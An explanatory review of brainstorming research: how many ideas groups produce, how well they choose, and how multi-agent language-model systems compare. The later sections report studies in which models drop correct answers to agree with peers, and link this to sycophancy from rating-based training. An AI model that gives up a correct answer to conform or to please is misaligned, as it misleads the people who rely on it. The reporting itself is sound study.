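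Groups whose members never saw each other's routes found the best solution more often than groups in constant contact, but their average solution was worse. Groups with intermittent contact had nearly as good an average as those in constant contact, and still found many of the best solutions. Associations Now's *Wanna Improve Creativity?* (2018) describes this mixture of isolation and collaboration as the best of both worlds. Even the strongest performers improved by learning from weaker ones when contact was intermittent, but not when it was constant.

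In route finding, constant contact raises the group's average because people can copy a better route as soon as they see it. Copying adds nothing to a shared list of ideas, where duplicates count only once, but constant contact still leads everyone to work on the same thing. People may therefore need even less contact to produce a long and varied list than Bernstein, Shore and Lazer's results suggest.

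## Do more ideas lead to a better final choice?

Groups produce more ideas when members write alone or share ideas on paper or on screen than when they talk, but most groups will carry out only one or two. A longer list helps them only if it contains a better idea and somebody recognises it.

Rietzschel gives the example of a problem for which one idea in fifty is excellent. A list of 20 ideas then has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one excellent idea, and a list of 100 has an 87 per cent chance. But someone who picks at random from either list has only a 2 per cent chance of choosing an excellent idea.

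### What a longer list is worth

Suppose that the quality of each idea is drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely quality varies. The best of *n* ideas then has an average quality of *m* + *s* × E(*n*), where E(*n*) is the average maximum of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E(*n*) is about 1.87 for 20 ideas and 2.43 for 80.

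If ideas score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 20 would score about 69 and the best of 80 about 74, so quadrupling the number of ideas adds less than six points. The best of 20 ideas with a standard deviation of 13 would also score about 74, so a more varied list can produce as good a best idea as a much longer one.

Ideas on a real list are seldom independent. If seven colleagues all misjudge what their customers want, all their ideas will be worse for it, and the same can happen when copies of one language model write the list. Let *r* be the correlation between the quality of any two ideas. Each idea's quality then has a part that the whole list shares, which accounts for a fraction *r* of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and a part of its own, which accounts for the rest. Choosing the best idea can improve only the second part, whose standard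 deviation is *s* × √(1 − *r*), because the shared part is the same for every idea on the list. With *r* at 0.5, the best of 80 ideas is on average 1.72 standard deviations above the mean, which is less than the 1.87 for the best of 20 independent ideas and about the same as for the best of 14.

So far, the chooser has always found the best idea. Now suppose that a judge chooses the idea they rate highest, and that their ratings have a correlation *c* with true quality. On average, the top-rated idea's rating is E(*n*) standard deviations above the mean, partly because of the judge's mistakes. Its true quality is on average only *c* × E(*n*) standard deviations above the mean.

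| | Chosen idea, 20 on the list | Chosen idea, 80 on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ideas, perfect judge | 68.7 | 74.3 |
| *r* = 0.5, perfect judge | 63.2 | 67.2 |
| Independent ideas, *c* = 0.2 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
| *r* = 0.5, *c* = 0.2 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

A weak judge loses most of the benefit of a long list. With *c* at 0.2, quadrupling a list of 20 ideas adds about one point to the chosen idea's score. Doubling *c* to 0.4 with the original 20 ideas raises the score to 57.5, which the weaker judge would need about 6,000 independent ideas to reach.

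These figures depend on the shape of the distribution. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) use a more flexible family of distributions, which they found fits data from real organisations reasonably well. In one member of that family, the Gumbel distribution, every doubling of the list raises the quality of the best idea by about 0.54 standard deviations, while under the normal distribution going from 40 ideas to 80 adds only 0.27. In fields where a few ideas are far better than the rest, long lists therefore help more than the table shows.

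The table also assumes that every pair of ideas is equally correlated. Real lists contain clusters of similar ideas, such as five versions of cheaper parking. A list with many different clusters should do better than an equally long list on one theme.

### Testing groups on their best ideas

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich argued that most brainstorming research had measured the wrong thing, because a firm would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 good ones. They identified four factors that determine the quality of the chosen idea: the average quality of the ideas, their number, the variance in their quality, and the group's ability to tell which are best. These correspond to *m*, *n*, *s* and *c*.

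Their experiment used 44 students from a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania, all with practice in brainstorming. In groups of four, the students thought of new products for a sporting goods shop or for student rooms. In the team condition, they worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid condition, they worked alone for 10 minutes, ranked their own ideas, and then worked together for 20 minutes. In both conditions, the groups then had five minutes to agree on their five best ideas. Every student took part in both conditions, with the order varied.

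The students produced 443 ideas. Forty-one MBA students then rated them for business value, and 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy each product. Both panels used a scale from 1 to 10, and each idea received at least 20 ratings from the MBA students and 44 from the college students.

| | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Average business value | 4.79 | 4.52 |
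| Average purchase intent | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Business value of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Purchase intent for the five best ideas | 6.20 | 5.30 |

The hybrid groups did significantly better on every measure. Girotra and colleagues report that these groups produced about three times as many ideas, although their averages give a ratio of 2.4. The hybrid groups' lead in the quality of their best ideas was about three times their lead in average quality, so comparing only the averages would have missed most of the benefit.

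The best-of-*n* reasoning accounts for this gap rather well. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, lists 13 sample ideas whose average ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.1. With that spread, the top five of 28 ideas should beat the top five of 12 by nearly 0.6 of a point. The hybrid groups' higher average adds 0.27, for a total of about 0.83, close to the observed gap in business value of 0.85. Thirteen ideas are too few for the close match to mean much, but the calculation suggests that roughly two-thirds of the advantage came from having more ideas.

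The evidence on variance is weaker. The researchers found no significant difference between the two methods, but they calculated variance from individual ratings, which mixes differences between ideas with disagreements between raters. For business value, that variance is about 6.5, while the variance of the 13 sample ideas' average ratings is only about 1.1. Most of the measured variance is therefore probably disagreement between raters, which could easily hide a difference between the methods in how much their ideas varied.

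Each condition also had only 11 groups. The statistical tests on quality count every rating as an observation, which gives 8,950 observations for business value. More raters make each idea's score more reliable, but they can't show whether another 11 groups would behave the same way.

**Building on ideas.** The experiment also tested Osborn's fourth rule. Three coders sorted each idea by type of product, activity or room, and main benefit. An idea scored one point for each category it shared with the previous idea. Teams scored higher than hybrid groups (2.41 against 2.20 out of 3), but this similarity did not lead to more or better ideas. In one of the two analyses of quality, it was associated with worse ideas.

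This is a rough measure of building. It misses cases where someone improves an idea from ten minutes earlier, and it counts two similar products as building even when neither idea came from the other. People working alone also tend to think of related ideas in runs. The result is evidence against the belief that staying on the subject makes the next idea better. It is weaker evidence about deliberate efforts to improve or combine ideas, which worked better in the experiments by Kohn, Paulus and Choi.

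### Why an earlier version found the opposite

Readers who look up this research may find the opposite conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* summarises a January 2008 working paper by Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, in which hybrid groups had more ideas and better ideas on average, but pure team brainstorming consistently produced both the very best idea and the very worst. Girotra told the magazine that "for the very best idea, you need to have a pure brainstorming group". Knowledge at Wharton's *How Group Dynamics May Be Killing Innovation* describes the later version, in which including time alone gives better results.

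The 2009 version comes with a letter to the journal's reviewers explaining the changes. The reviewers had objected that the raters came from the same student population as the people who produced the ideas. Girotra and colleagues kept the ideas but had the MBA students and the potential customers rate them instead. They also removed duplicate ideas from the pooled lists, stopped treating ideas as independent of one another, and toned down claims that an editor considered overstated.

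The letter does not identify which change reversed the result, but the new ratings are the most likely cause. Removing duplicates shortens the hybrid groups' lists, so if it had any effect, it should have put them at a disadvantage. The teams' earlier lead came from greater variation in the quality of their ideas, and that difference in variance was no longer significant with the new ratings.

A comparison of best ideas depends on only a few ideas from each group, so a different panel of raters can easily change which group wins. The later version is more trustworthy because outsiders rated the ideas, but it is a single experiment, and the teams' ideas still varied slightly more in business value.

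Evidence from outside the laboratory is also less favourable to solitary work. Girotra and colleagues cite a patent study by Singh and Fleming, in which collaboration led to fewer poor inventions and more very good ones, as judged by later citations. However, it is hard to tell from patent records how many hours went into each invention. Inventors who collaborate for months also do much of their thinking alone, so these results don't show what happens in an hour-long meeting.

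### Choosing from the list

The five best ideas in the Pennsylvania experiment were the ones the outside raters liked most, and the groups were poor at finding them. In the hybrid condition, the rank correlation between students' rankings and the raters' was 0.16 for business value and 0.18 for purchase intent. In the team condition, it was 0.08 and 0.10. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

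Girotra and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that hybrid groups judge their ideas better than teams do. The published significance levels imply that the team correlations are based on about 48 ideas and the hybrid ones on about 237, and with so few team ideas the difference could easily be chance. The hybrid total is also far more than the 55 ideas that 11 groups would pick at five each, so it presumably includes the rankings people made while working alone. The comparison of "selected" ideas seems to have the same problem, and therefore can't show how good the groups' final choices were.

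Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) ran a better test of choice in *Productivity is not enough*. Psychology students at the University of Amsterdam worked in groups of three on ways to improve teaching in their department, either talking together or working alone in separate rooms. Afterwards, each talking group chose its four best ideas, and so did each person who had worked alone. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility. The researchers compared the top three choices of each talking group with the first choice of each member of a nominal group.

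| Average per group | Nominal | Talking |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| Ideas above average in both originality and feasibility | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality of the top choices | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| Feasibility of the top choices | 3.85 | 3.77 |

The nominal groups had three times as many good ideas as the talking groups, but their choices were no better. Neither kind of group chose ideas significantly better than the average idea on its list, so choosing at random would have worked about as well. The students were still satisfied, and those in the talking groups were more satisfied with both their choice and how they made it.

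The experiment has a weakness that favours the talking groups. Nominal groups had more ideas in total, but their members never saw each other's ideas, so each person chose from about 19 while a talking group chose from 27.

Rietzschel describes two other experiments that avoided this problem. In Faure's 2004 study, each member picked five favourites from the group's pool, and the group then agreed on the best three. Nominal groups again had more ideas and more original ones, but they chose no better than groups that had talked from the start. Putman and Paulus had the members of nominal groups meet to choose five ideas from their combined lists. These groups chose more original ideas than talking groups did, but not more feasible ones. Rietzschel draws on a 2003 report of this experiment, and Putman and Paulus probably published the work in 2009.

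The two results may conflict less than they seem to. In Putman and Paulus's experiment, the nominal groups' ideas were also more original on average, so even a random pick would have been more original. Putman and Paulus found no difference in how well the two kinds of group chose. Both chose ideas that were 60 to 70 per cent as original as the five most original ideas available. The nominal groups seem to have gained from a higher *m*, not a better *c*.

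### Does quantity predict quality?

Longer lists of ideas tend to contain more good ideas. The correlation between the total number of ideas and the number of good ones was 0.82 in Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment. Parnes and Meadow found 0.69 in 1959, and Rietzschel found the same figure in the Amsterdam data. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because every good idea also counts towards the total.

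Researchers disagree about why the relationship holds. According to the chance view, which Rietzschel associates with Dean Simonton, each new idea is about as likely to be good as the last, so the only way to get more good ideas is to have more ideas. This fits the usual finding that people who produce more ideas don't have better ones on average. The other view is that ideas become more original as people explore one part of a problem in more depth, as happened in Rietzschel's experiments on health. Over a whole session, the chance view still describes the results well.

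In the Amsterdam experiment, the number of ideas was not significantly correlated with either the originality (−0.13) or the feasibility (−0.19) of the ideas chosen. The number of good ideas on the list was also unrelated to the quality of the chosen ones. The average quality of the list did predict the quality of the choice, as one would expect if people choose more or less at random.

These results make a large benefit from a longer list unlikely for groups that choose as these students did, but a small benefit is still possible. If *c* is 0.2, going from 27 ideas to 57 should improve the chosen idea by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which is far too small a gain for an experiment with 42 groups to detect.

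### Why people choose feasible ideas over original ones

The students may have wanted something other than what the researchers were measuring. Many of them were discussing complaints about their own courses. A student who wants smaller classes can reasonably choose that idea, even if a rater gives it the lowest mark for originality.

Rietzschel first tested whether clearer instructions would help. He gave 30 students lists of ideas from the earlier experiment and told half of them to choose ideas that were both original and feasible. They chose no better than the other half. In another experiment, some students had to cross out unsuitable ideas before choosing, while others marked promising ones. Crossing out was meant to stop people from overlooking good ideas. It left a longer shortlist (10 ideas against 6), but the final choices didn't improve.

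Next, he had 85 students rate 50 ideas to find out whether they could recognise originality. Their average ratings agreed closely with those of trained raters, so they could. But the harder students tried to choose "the best" ideas, the more they looked for feasible and desirable ones and the less they looked for original ones.

Students chose more original ideas when they were asked for the "most creative" ones, and a later experiment that asked for originality had the same result. Rating every idea before choosing made no difference. So the students were able to pick out original ideas but weren't inclined to, and they were less satisfied when they had to choose this way.

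Asking for originality and feasibility together probably failed because people see the two as opposites. In the lists, they were only weakly negatively correlated, at around −0.25, so some ideas score reasonably well on both. Rietzschel points out that people tend to conform and that groups often dislike members who stand out, which gives someone in a meeting another reason to back the safe idea.

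Preferring feasible ideas makes sense if the group has to carry out its choice soon. It is a problem when a leader has asked for something new, because members no longer have to defer judgement once they start choosing, and they drop the wild ideas. A leader could ask members to pick the most original ideas first and then consider feasibility only within that shortlist. The evidence supports asking for one quality at a time, although none of these experiments tested that sequence.

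### How good is the vote in the nominal group technique?

None of these experiments tested NGT's private vote. Girotra and colleagues call their hybrid method the nominal group technique in the 2009 version of their paper, but their groups chose five ideas by consensus.

Voting this way can improve the choice because many of the members' individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose each member's ratings correlate only 0.2 with true quality, and different members make unrelated mistakes. The average rating of seven members then correlates about 0.48 with quality. On the earlier scale, the quality of the idea chosen from a list of 20 rises from 53.7 to 58.9, a much larger gain than one judge would get from 60 more ideas.

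The benefit depends on members judging separately. If they have influenced one another so much that any two members' ratings correlate at 0.5, the seven together reach only 0.26, and the chosen idea scores 54.9. The general formula is *c* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*q*), where *k* is the number of members and *q* is the correlation between two members' ratings. It assumes that all members are equally good judges and rate every idea, but NGT members rank only five.

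Burton's 1987 finding that even slight negative discussion can sway an NGT vote is therefore a concern. Members hear a critical remark together just before they vote, so it can push all of them in the same direction. An item needs only a few supporters to do well, so the tally is sensitive to losing even one. In the Arkansas example, item 12 tied for second with 11 points from three voters. If one remark had persuaded the voter who ranked it first to leave it out, it would have fallen to 6 points, just ahead of an item that only one person voted for.

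A vote that changes after criticism is not necessarily worse. The critic may know that the city tried the idea five years ago and it failed, and saying so improves everyone's judgement. Burton's result shows that votes change after criticism, but the argument for restricting criticism depends on how often the critic is right.

Boje and Murnighan's NGT groups did poorly on questions with known answers, such as the diameter of Jupiter. But Rietzschel cites experiments by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues in which groups did better than individuals on another task with a right answer, deciding which hypothesis explained a pattern. In such a task, a member who finds the answer can show the others why it is correct. Members can't do that for the diameter of Jupiter, and they usually can't do it for a new product.

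The guides' advice to clarify ideas without arguing over them therefore suits choices that no one can settle by proof, but it would hurt the group when one member could prove the answer. A leader who isn't sure which kind of question the group faces could hold a private vote before the discussion and another after it. If an idea loses most of its support between the votes, the group can ask what the objections were and whether they were true.

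## Which of these causes apply to language-model agents?

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe how agents usually debate a question with a right answer. Each agent first answers alone. In the next round, each receives the question, its own earlier answer and the other agents' answers with their reasoning, and writes a new answer. After the last round, the majority answer wins. Agents that generate ideas often take turns instead, each reading the whole discussion so far before contributing. In both cases, agents exchange only text, and the underlying model stays the same throughout. The causes of productivity loss in human groups can therefore affect agents only through the text they read.

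| Cause in people | Nearest counterpart in agents |
|---|---|
| Production blocking | delay, and the cost of rereading the transcript |
| Evaluation apprehension | dropping one's own answer for the group's |
| Matching | repeating the form and content of earlier turns |
| Free riding | no clear evidence of one |
| Fixation | earlier ideas in the transcript steer later ones |

### Waiting costs time and money

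People produce fewer ideas when they have to wait for a turn, probably because waiting breaks their train of thought. An agent does no thinking between turns that waiting could interrupt, and its earlier text stays in the transcript word for word. A program can also run many agents at once so that none of them waits.

If agents do take turns, the loss is in time and money. Suppose five agents each write four contributions of 200 words. Working apart, they finish in the time one agent needs for four contributions. In a discussion, the twenty contributions come one after another, which takes about five times as long. If each agent rereads the discussion so far before each contribution, the agents read 38,000 words in total to write 4,000.

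A long discussion can still lose ideas, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the other agents' answers are too long to fit, Wynn and colleagues' procedure has a model summarise them, and a summary may leave out an unusual idea.

The number of ideas is also a less useful measure without blocking. People in a twelve-minute session run short of time, but one agent can list a hundred ideas in a single reply. A group of agents may instead lack ideas that differ from those already listed.

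### Giving way to the group

An agent has no reputation to protect, so it has no obvious reason to fear judgement. But it may still give up its own answer when the other agents disagree. This may be partly because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. Such training can make models sycophantic, meaning they tend to favour what the reader already believes over what is correct.

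Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave three models tasks along with a wrong answer attributed to a fictitious group of up to five other AI systems. GPT-5.4 solved every task in a set for general-purpose assistants when there was no group, but only 43 per cent with a group of two. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 23 per cent on software tasks and from 98 to 9 per cent on a third set. Gemini 3.1 Pro also yielded to the group, though less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

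In one condition, the model's written reasoning scored 0.68 for validity on a scale from 0 to 1, yet only 23 per cent of its final answers were right. This resembles a person who works out the answer and then keeps quiet. Shehata and Li call the mismatch between reasoning and answer deliberate, but it doesn't establish a motive.

Their imaginary peers were always wrong, but real peers are sometimes right. Wynn and colleagues had groups of three agents debate for two rounds, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models by current standards. They compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after the debate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after debate for four of their ten groups.

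| Group | Common-sense questions | Exam questions | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy on the common-sense questions in all ten groups, though some of the losses were too small to distinguish from chance. Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising the agents a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce these switches.

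Some of those agents might have changed their minds without a debate. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* with five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The copies answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,048. They then answered nearly all of the disputed questions again under three separate conditions: with no information about the others, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

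When the copies reconsidered on their own, they changed 37 per cent of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29 per cent to another copy's answer once they saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. So the agents did conform, but this corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong.

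Even so, after a debate in which they saw the others' full reasoning, the copies reached 77.35 per cent accuracy by majority vote, exactly the same as when they reconsidered alone, and they used 57 per cent more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers when reconsidering alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent, so a changed answer during a debate is weak evidence of peer pressure without a control in which the model reconsiders alone.

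Some debates go wrong because the agents all make the same mistake. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 per cent of the failures to agents reinforcing each other's errors. In another 17 per cent, the right answer came up but the final step did not select it, much as the human groups had good ideas on their lists but chose others.

All of these experiments used questions with right answers, where copying a better answer improves the vote. Even the kind of conformity that helped GPT-4o would hurt agents trying to produce a varied list of ideas, because copies don't count.

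### Do agents free ride?

Shehata and Li call their result "cognitive loafing", but they measured whether a model gave in to a group that was wrong, which a model can do even after working the problem out in full. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) titled their paper *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope as their team grows. But they measured how much agents' answers repeat each other, not how much effort the agents made.

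Agents don't get tired or bored, so the usual reasons for slacking don't apply. They could still produce less in a group, because models learn from text written by people who do slack. Repeating Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment with agents could test this, with some told that their own lists will be assessed and others that only the pooled list counts. A designer can avoid the problem by not telling the agents that they are in a group.

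### The transcript as a source of fixation

The students in Kohn and Smith's study got stuck on typical ideas that they read in a chat window. Agents are probably at least as prone to this, because a model generates each new word from all the text in its context, including the other agents' ideas. It can't choose to ignore them, as a person can.

The evidence that models fixate is less direct than the evidence that people do. A review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reports that the order and framing of a prompt can anchor a model's answers, but cautions that the mechanism may differ from the one that makes people fixate on AI suggestions. In *The paradox of creativity in generative AI*, ChatGPT produced more ideas than human participants did on a standard test of fixation, and its ideas covered more categories. One chatbot's list can therefore be broader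 than one person's, though a second copy of the chatbot may add much less to it than a second person would.

Matching probably takes the form of repetition in agents. People in a talking group settle for the pace of those around them, while an agent tends to continue in the style of the text it has just read. *M3MAD-Bench* identifies four types of failure, and in one of them a debate deteriorates over several rounds because the agents repeat themselves or drift from the required format.

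Fixation is easier to undo in agents than in people. Kohn and Smith's students needed a break to get past the ideas they had seen, but a program can restart an agent with an empty transcript. The restarted agent still has whatever the model learned in training, as does every other copy.

### Copies of one model share the same memory

People working apart come up with different ideas partly because they know different things. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If they also get the same prompt, their answers differ only because the program picks each word partly at random.

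Separate runs are thus independent only in the way that rolls of one loaded die are. No roll affects another, but most come up six. In the terms used earlier for idea quality, the correlation *r* between two runs can be high even if the agents never communicate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured this with up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On difficult four-choice questions, the copies' agreement was already about 0.97 before they communicated, where 1 means all answers are identical. Under the formula they use, *N* agents with agreement *ρ* are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents, so thirty such copies are equivalent to about 1.03.

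Agreement was lower on arithmetic problems with no options to choose from, at 0.51 before the agents communicated. Thirty agents that revised only their own answers ended up with the equivalent of about six different answers, while thirty that debated ended up with about 1.8, so debate removed most of the variety. Having fewer different answers can be a good sign when one of them is correct, but not when the task is to list ideas.

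Much of the similarity seems to come from early in training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) examined versions of the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 saved at different stages. The answers were already very similar after the first stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, and later stages increased the similarity only slightly.

Fortier and colleagues then trained a raw version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects. The model had a favourite metaphor for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, although no example had taught it one. After they added a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still used its favourite, a river, in 48 per cent of its answers about time. It picked up an implausible metaphor only after five to seven repetitions. Fortier and colleagues conclude that this kind of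 training can strengthen a preference the model already has but has difficulty introducing a new one.

### How alike are the ideas?

The largest study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users and reported detailed results for 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

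In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had its own distinctive ideas. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

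Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures overstate how often the models had the same idea. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found that two answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even if they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

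Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river. Among answers with only one metaphor, 85 per cent did, so ten picked at random would all include a river about one time in five. Of the twelve subjects they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study reports how varied people's own answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

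In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main analysis used seven models from different companies, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Participants listed uses for an everyday object such as a fork, wrote a chain of associated words, and wrote ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The table shows the average distance between two participants' answers on each test, where a higher number means the answers were more different.

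| Test | People | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.850 | 0.708 |
| Chain of words | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

Individually, the models scored about as well for originality as the people did. But the models' answers were much more similar to each other than people's were, even though the models came from seven companies. On the first test, this gap in similarity halves when only one-word answers count, which suggests that some of it came from the way models phrase their answers.

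Changing the prompt helped only partly. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as original and bold as possible and promised $200 for the top score, the distance on the first test rose to 0.576, still well below the human figure. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts designed to counter fixation made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas still resembled one another. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request made the answers more varied in meaning and the most common idea less dominant, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

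Using models from several companies may not help much either. In a separate comparison on the first test, five models from the Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, and the unrelated models had 0.445. Bertalanič and Fortuna did find that mixing three model families reduced the overlap between agents' answers. But they used questions with right answers, where models from different families may make different mistakes.

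Newer models seem to be more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Among models released around the same time, the average distance between different companies' models on the uses test fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues compared whole lists of uses without controlling for length, so part of the larger drop could reflect longer lists, which tend to overlap more. The smaller drop is a safer guide to everyday use.

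### When people share a chatbot

People's writing also becomes more alike when they get ideas from the same model. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had people write short stories, some with story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and enjoyable, with the largest gains for less creative writers, but those stories were more similar to one another.

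Each writer gains from using the model, but the group's ideas become less varied. This weakens the case for silent writing in the nominal group technique. If seven people ask the same chatbot for suggestions before the meeting, they may arrive with much the same list even though they have not spoken to each other. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes researchers who found preliminary signs that people's ideas stay more uniform after they stop using AI.

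### Counting different ideas with the Vendi score

Pairwise similarity doesn't tell a designer how many different ideas a list contains. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, turns the similarities into an effective number of different ideas. To calculate it for *n* ideas:

1. Put the similarity of every pair in an *n* × *n* table, with 1 for each idea's similarity to itself.
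2. Divide every entry by *n* and find the eigenvalues of the table, λ₁ to λₙ. These numbers add up to 1 and show how the list is spread over separate directions of meaning.
3. Calculate their entropy, *H* = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, counting any zero eigenvalue as contributing nothing.
4. The score is e to the power *H*.

In an example with four ideas for the town library, two versions of the same idea have a similarity of 1 and two different ideas have a similarity of 0.

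| Four ideas on the list | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday opening, worded four ways | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Sunday opening worded two ways, a café worded two ways | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Sunday opening, café, tool lending, homework club | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

In practice, embeddings of different ideas rarely have a similarity of zero. Four different ideas with pairwise similarities of 0.7, which Schaeffer and colleagues found typical, have a Vendi score of only about 2.2. The score is therefore best used to compare lists of the same length, on the same question, with the same embedding model.

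Used that way, the Vendi score agrees fairly well with human judgement. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked five experts which of two sets of research proposals was more diverse, and the score matched their answer in 87 per cent of comparisons. In their experiments with agents that held discussions, the score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

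## What happens when language-model agents generate ideas apart or together?

In most of the comparisons in two 2026 studies, agents that wrote their first ideas apart did no better, and often did worse, than agents that could read each other's ideas from the start, which is the reverse of the usual finding in people. The studies' main conclusions seem opposed, but their detailed results conflict much less. Chen and colleagues concluded that discussion makes agents' ideas more alike, and that a period of silent writing at the start helps to keep them different. Hu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, found that one kind of discussion raised people's ratings of GPT-4.1's ideas by 45 per cent.

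### What the diversity scores measure

Chen and colleagues had agents write research proposals on 20 topics in machine learning, such as robotics and causal reasoning. Most groups had three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. The agents talked for four rounds, and in the fifth one of them turned the discussion into a single proposal. Each kind of group wrote 50 proposals per topic, or 1,000 in total, and the whole study produced over 10,000.

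Their Vendi scores compare the final proposals of separate groups. A low score means that 50 groups working on the same topic ended up with much the same proposal. The scores don't measure how many ideas came up during each discussion, which is what experiments with people count. Within a discussion, the agents' contributions became more varied from round to round, even as the group settled on a general direction.

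The researchers scored the 50 proposals on each topic and averaged the 20 results. They also scored the proposals on all topics together, but that score partly reflects differences between topics, such as robotics and fairness. The within-topic scores are more relevant to someone who wants many different ideas on one question. They are mostly between 2 and 3.5, and are useful for comparing kinds of group, not for counting ideas.

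### Silent writing led early and then fell behind

Chen and colleagues modelled one format on NGT. Each agent writes its first contribution without seeing the others', then the agents discuss for three rounds and one writes the proposal. It has no round-robin list or private vote, so it mainly tests NGT's silent first step. Another format splits the agents into random subgroups in each round. Agents can read only their own subgroup's messages, and a leader who has read the last few rounds writes the proposal.

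Groups that began in silence had the most varied contributions at the start. The subgroups' contributions became more varied about halfway through, and subgroups kept criticism going longest. GPT-4o-mini rated how far each message challenged the one before it, from 1 to 10, and the measure of criticism was the number of messages that scored 7 or more.

Silent writing led early on, but no longer led in the proposals. The table compares the average Vendi score within topics for silent writing and for open discussion, in which every agent reads the whole conversation and speaks in turn.

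| Model and personas | Open discussion | Silent writing first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, first-year PhD students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, experts from three fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

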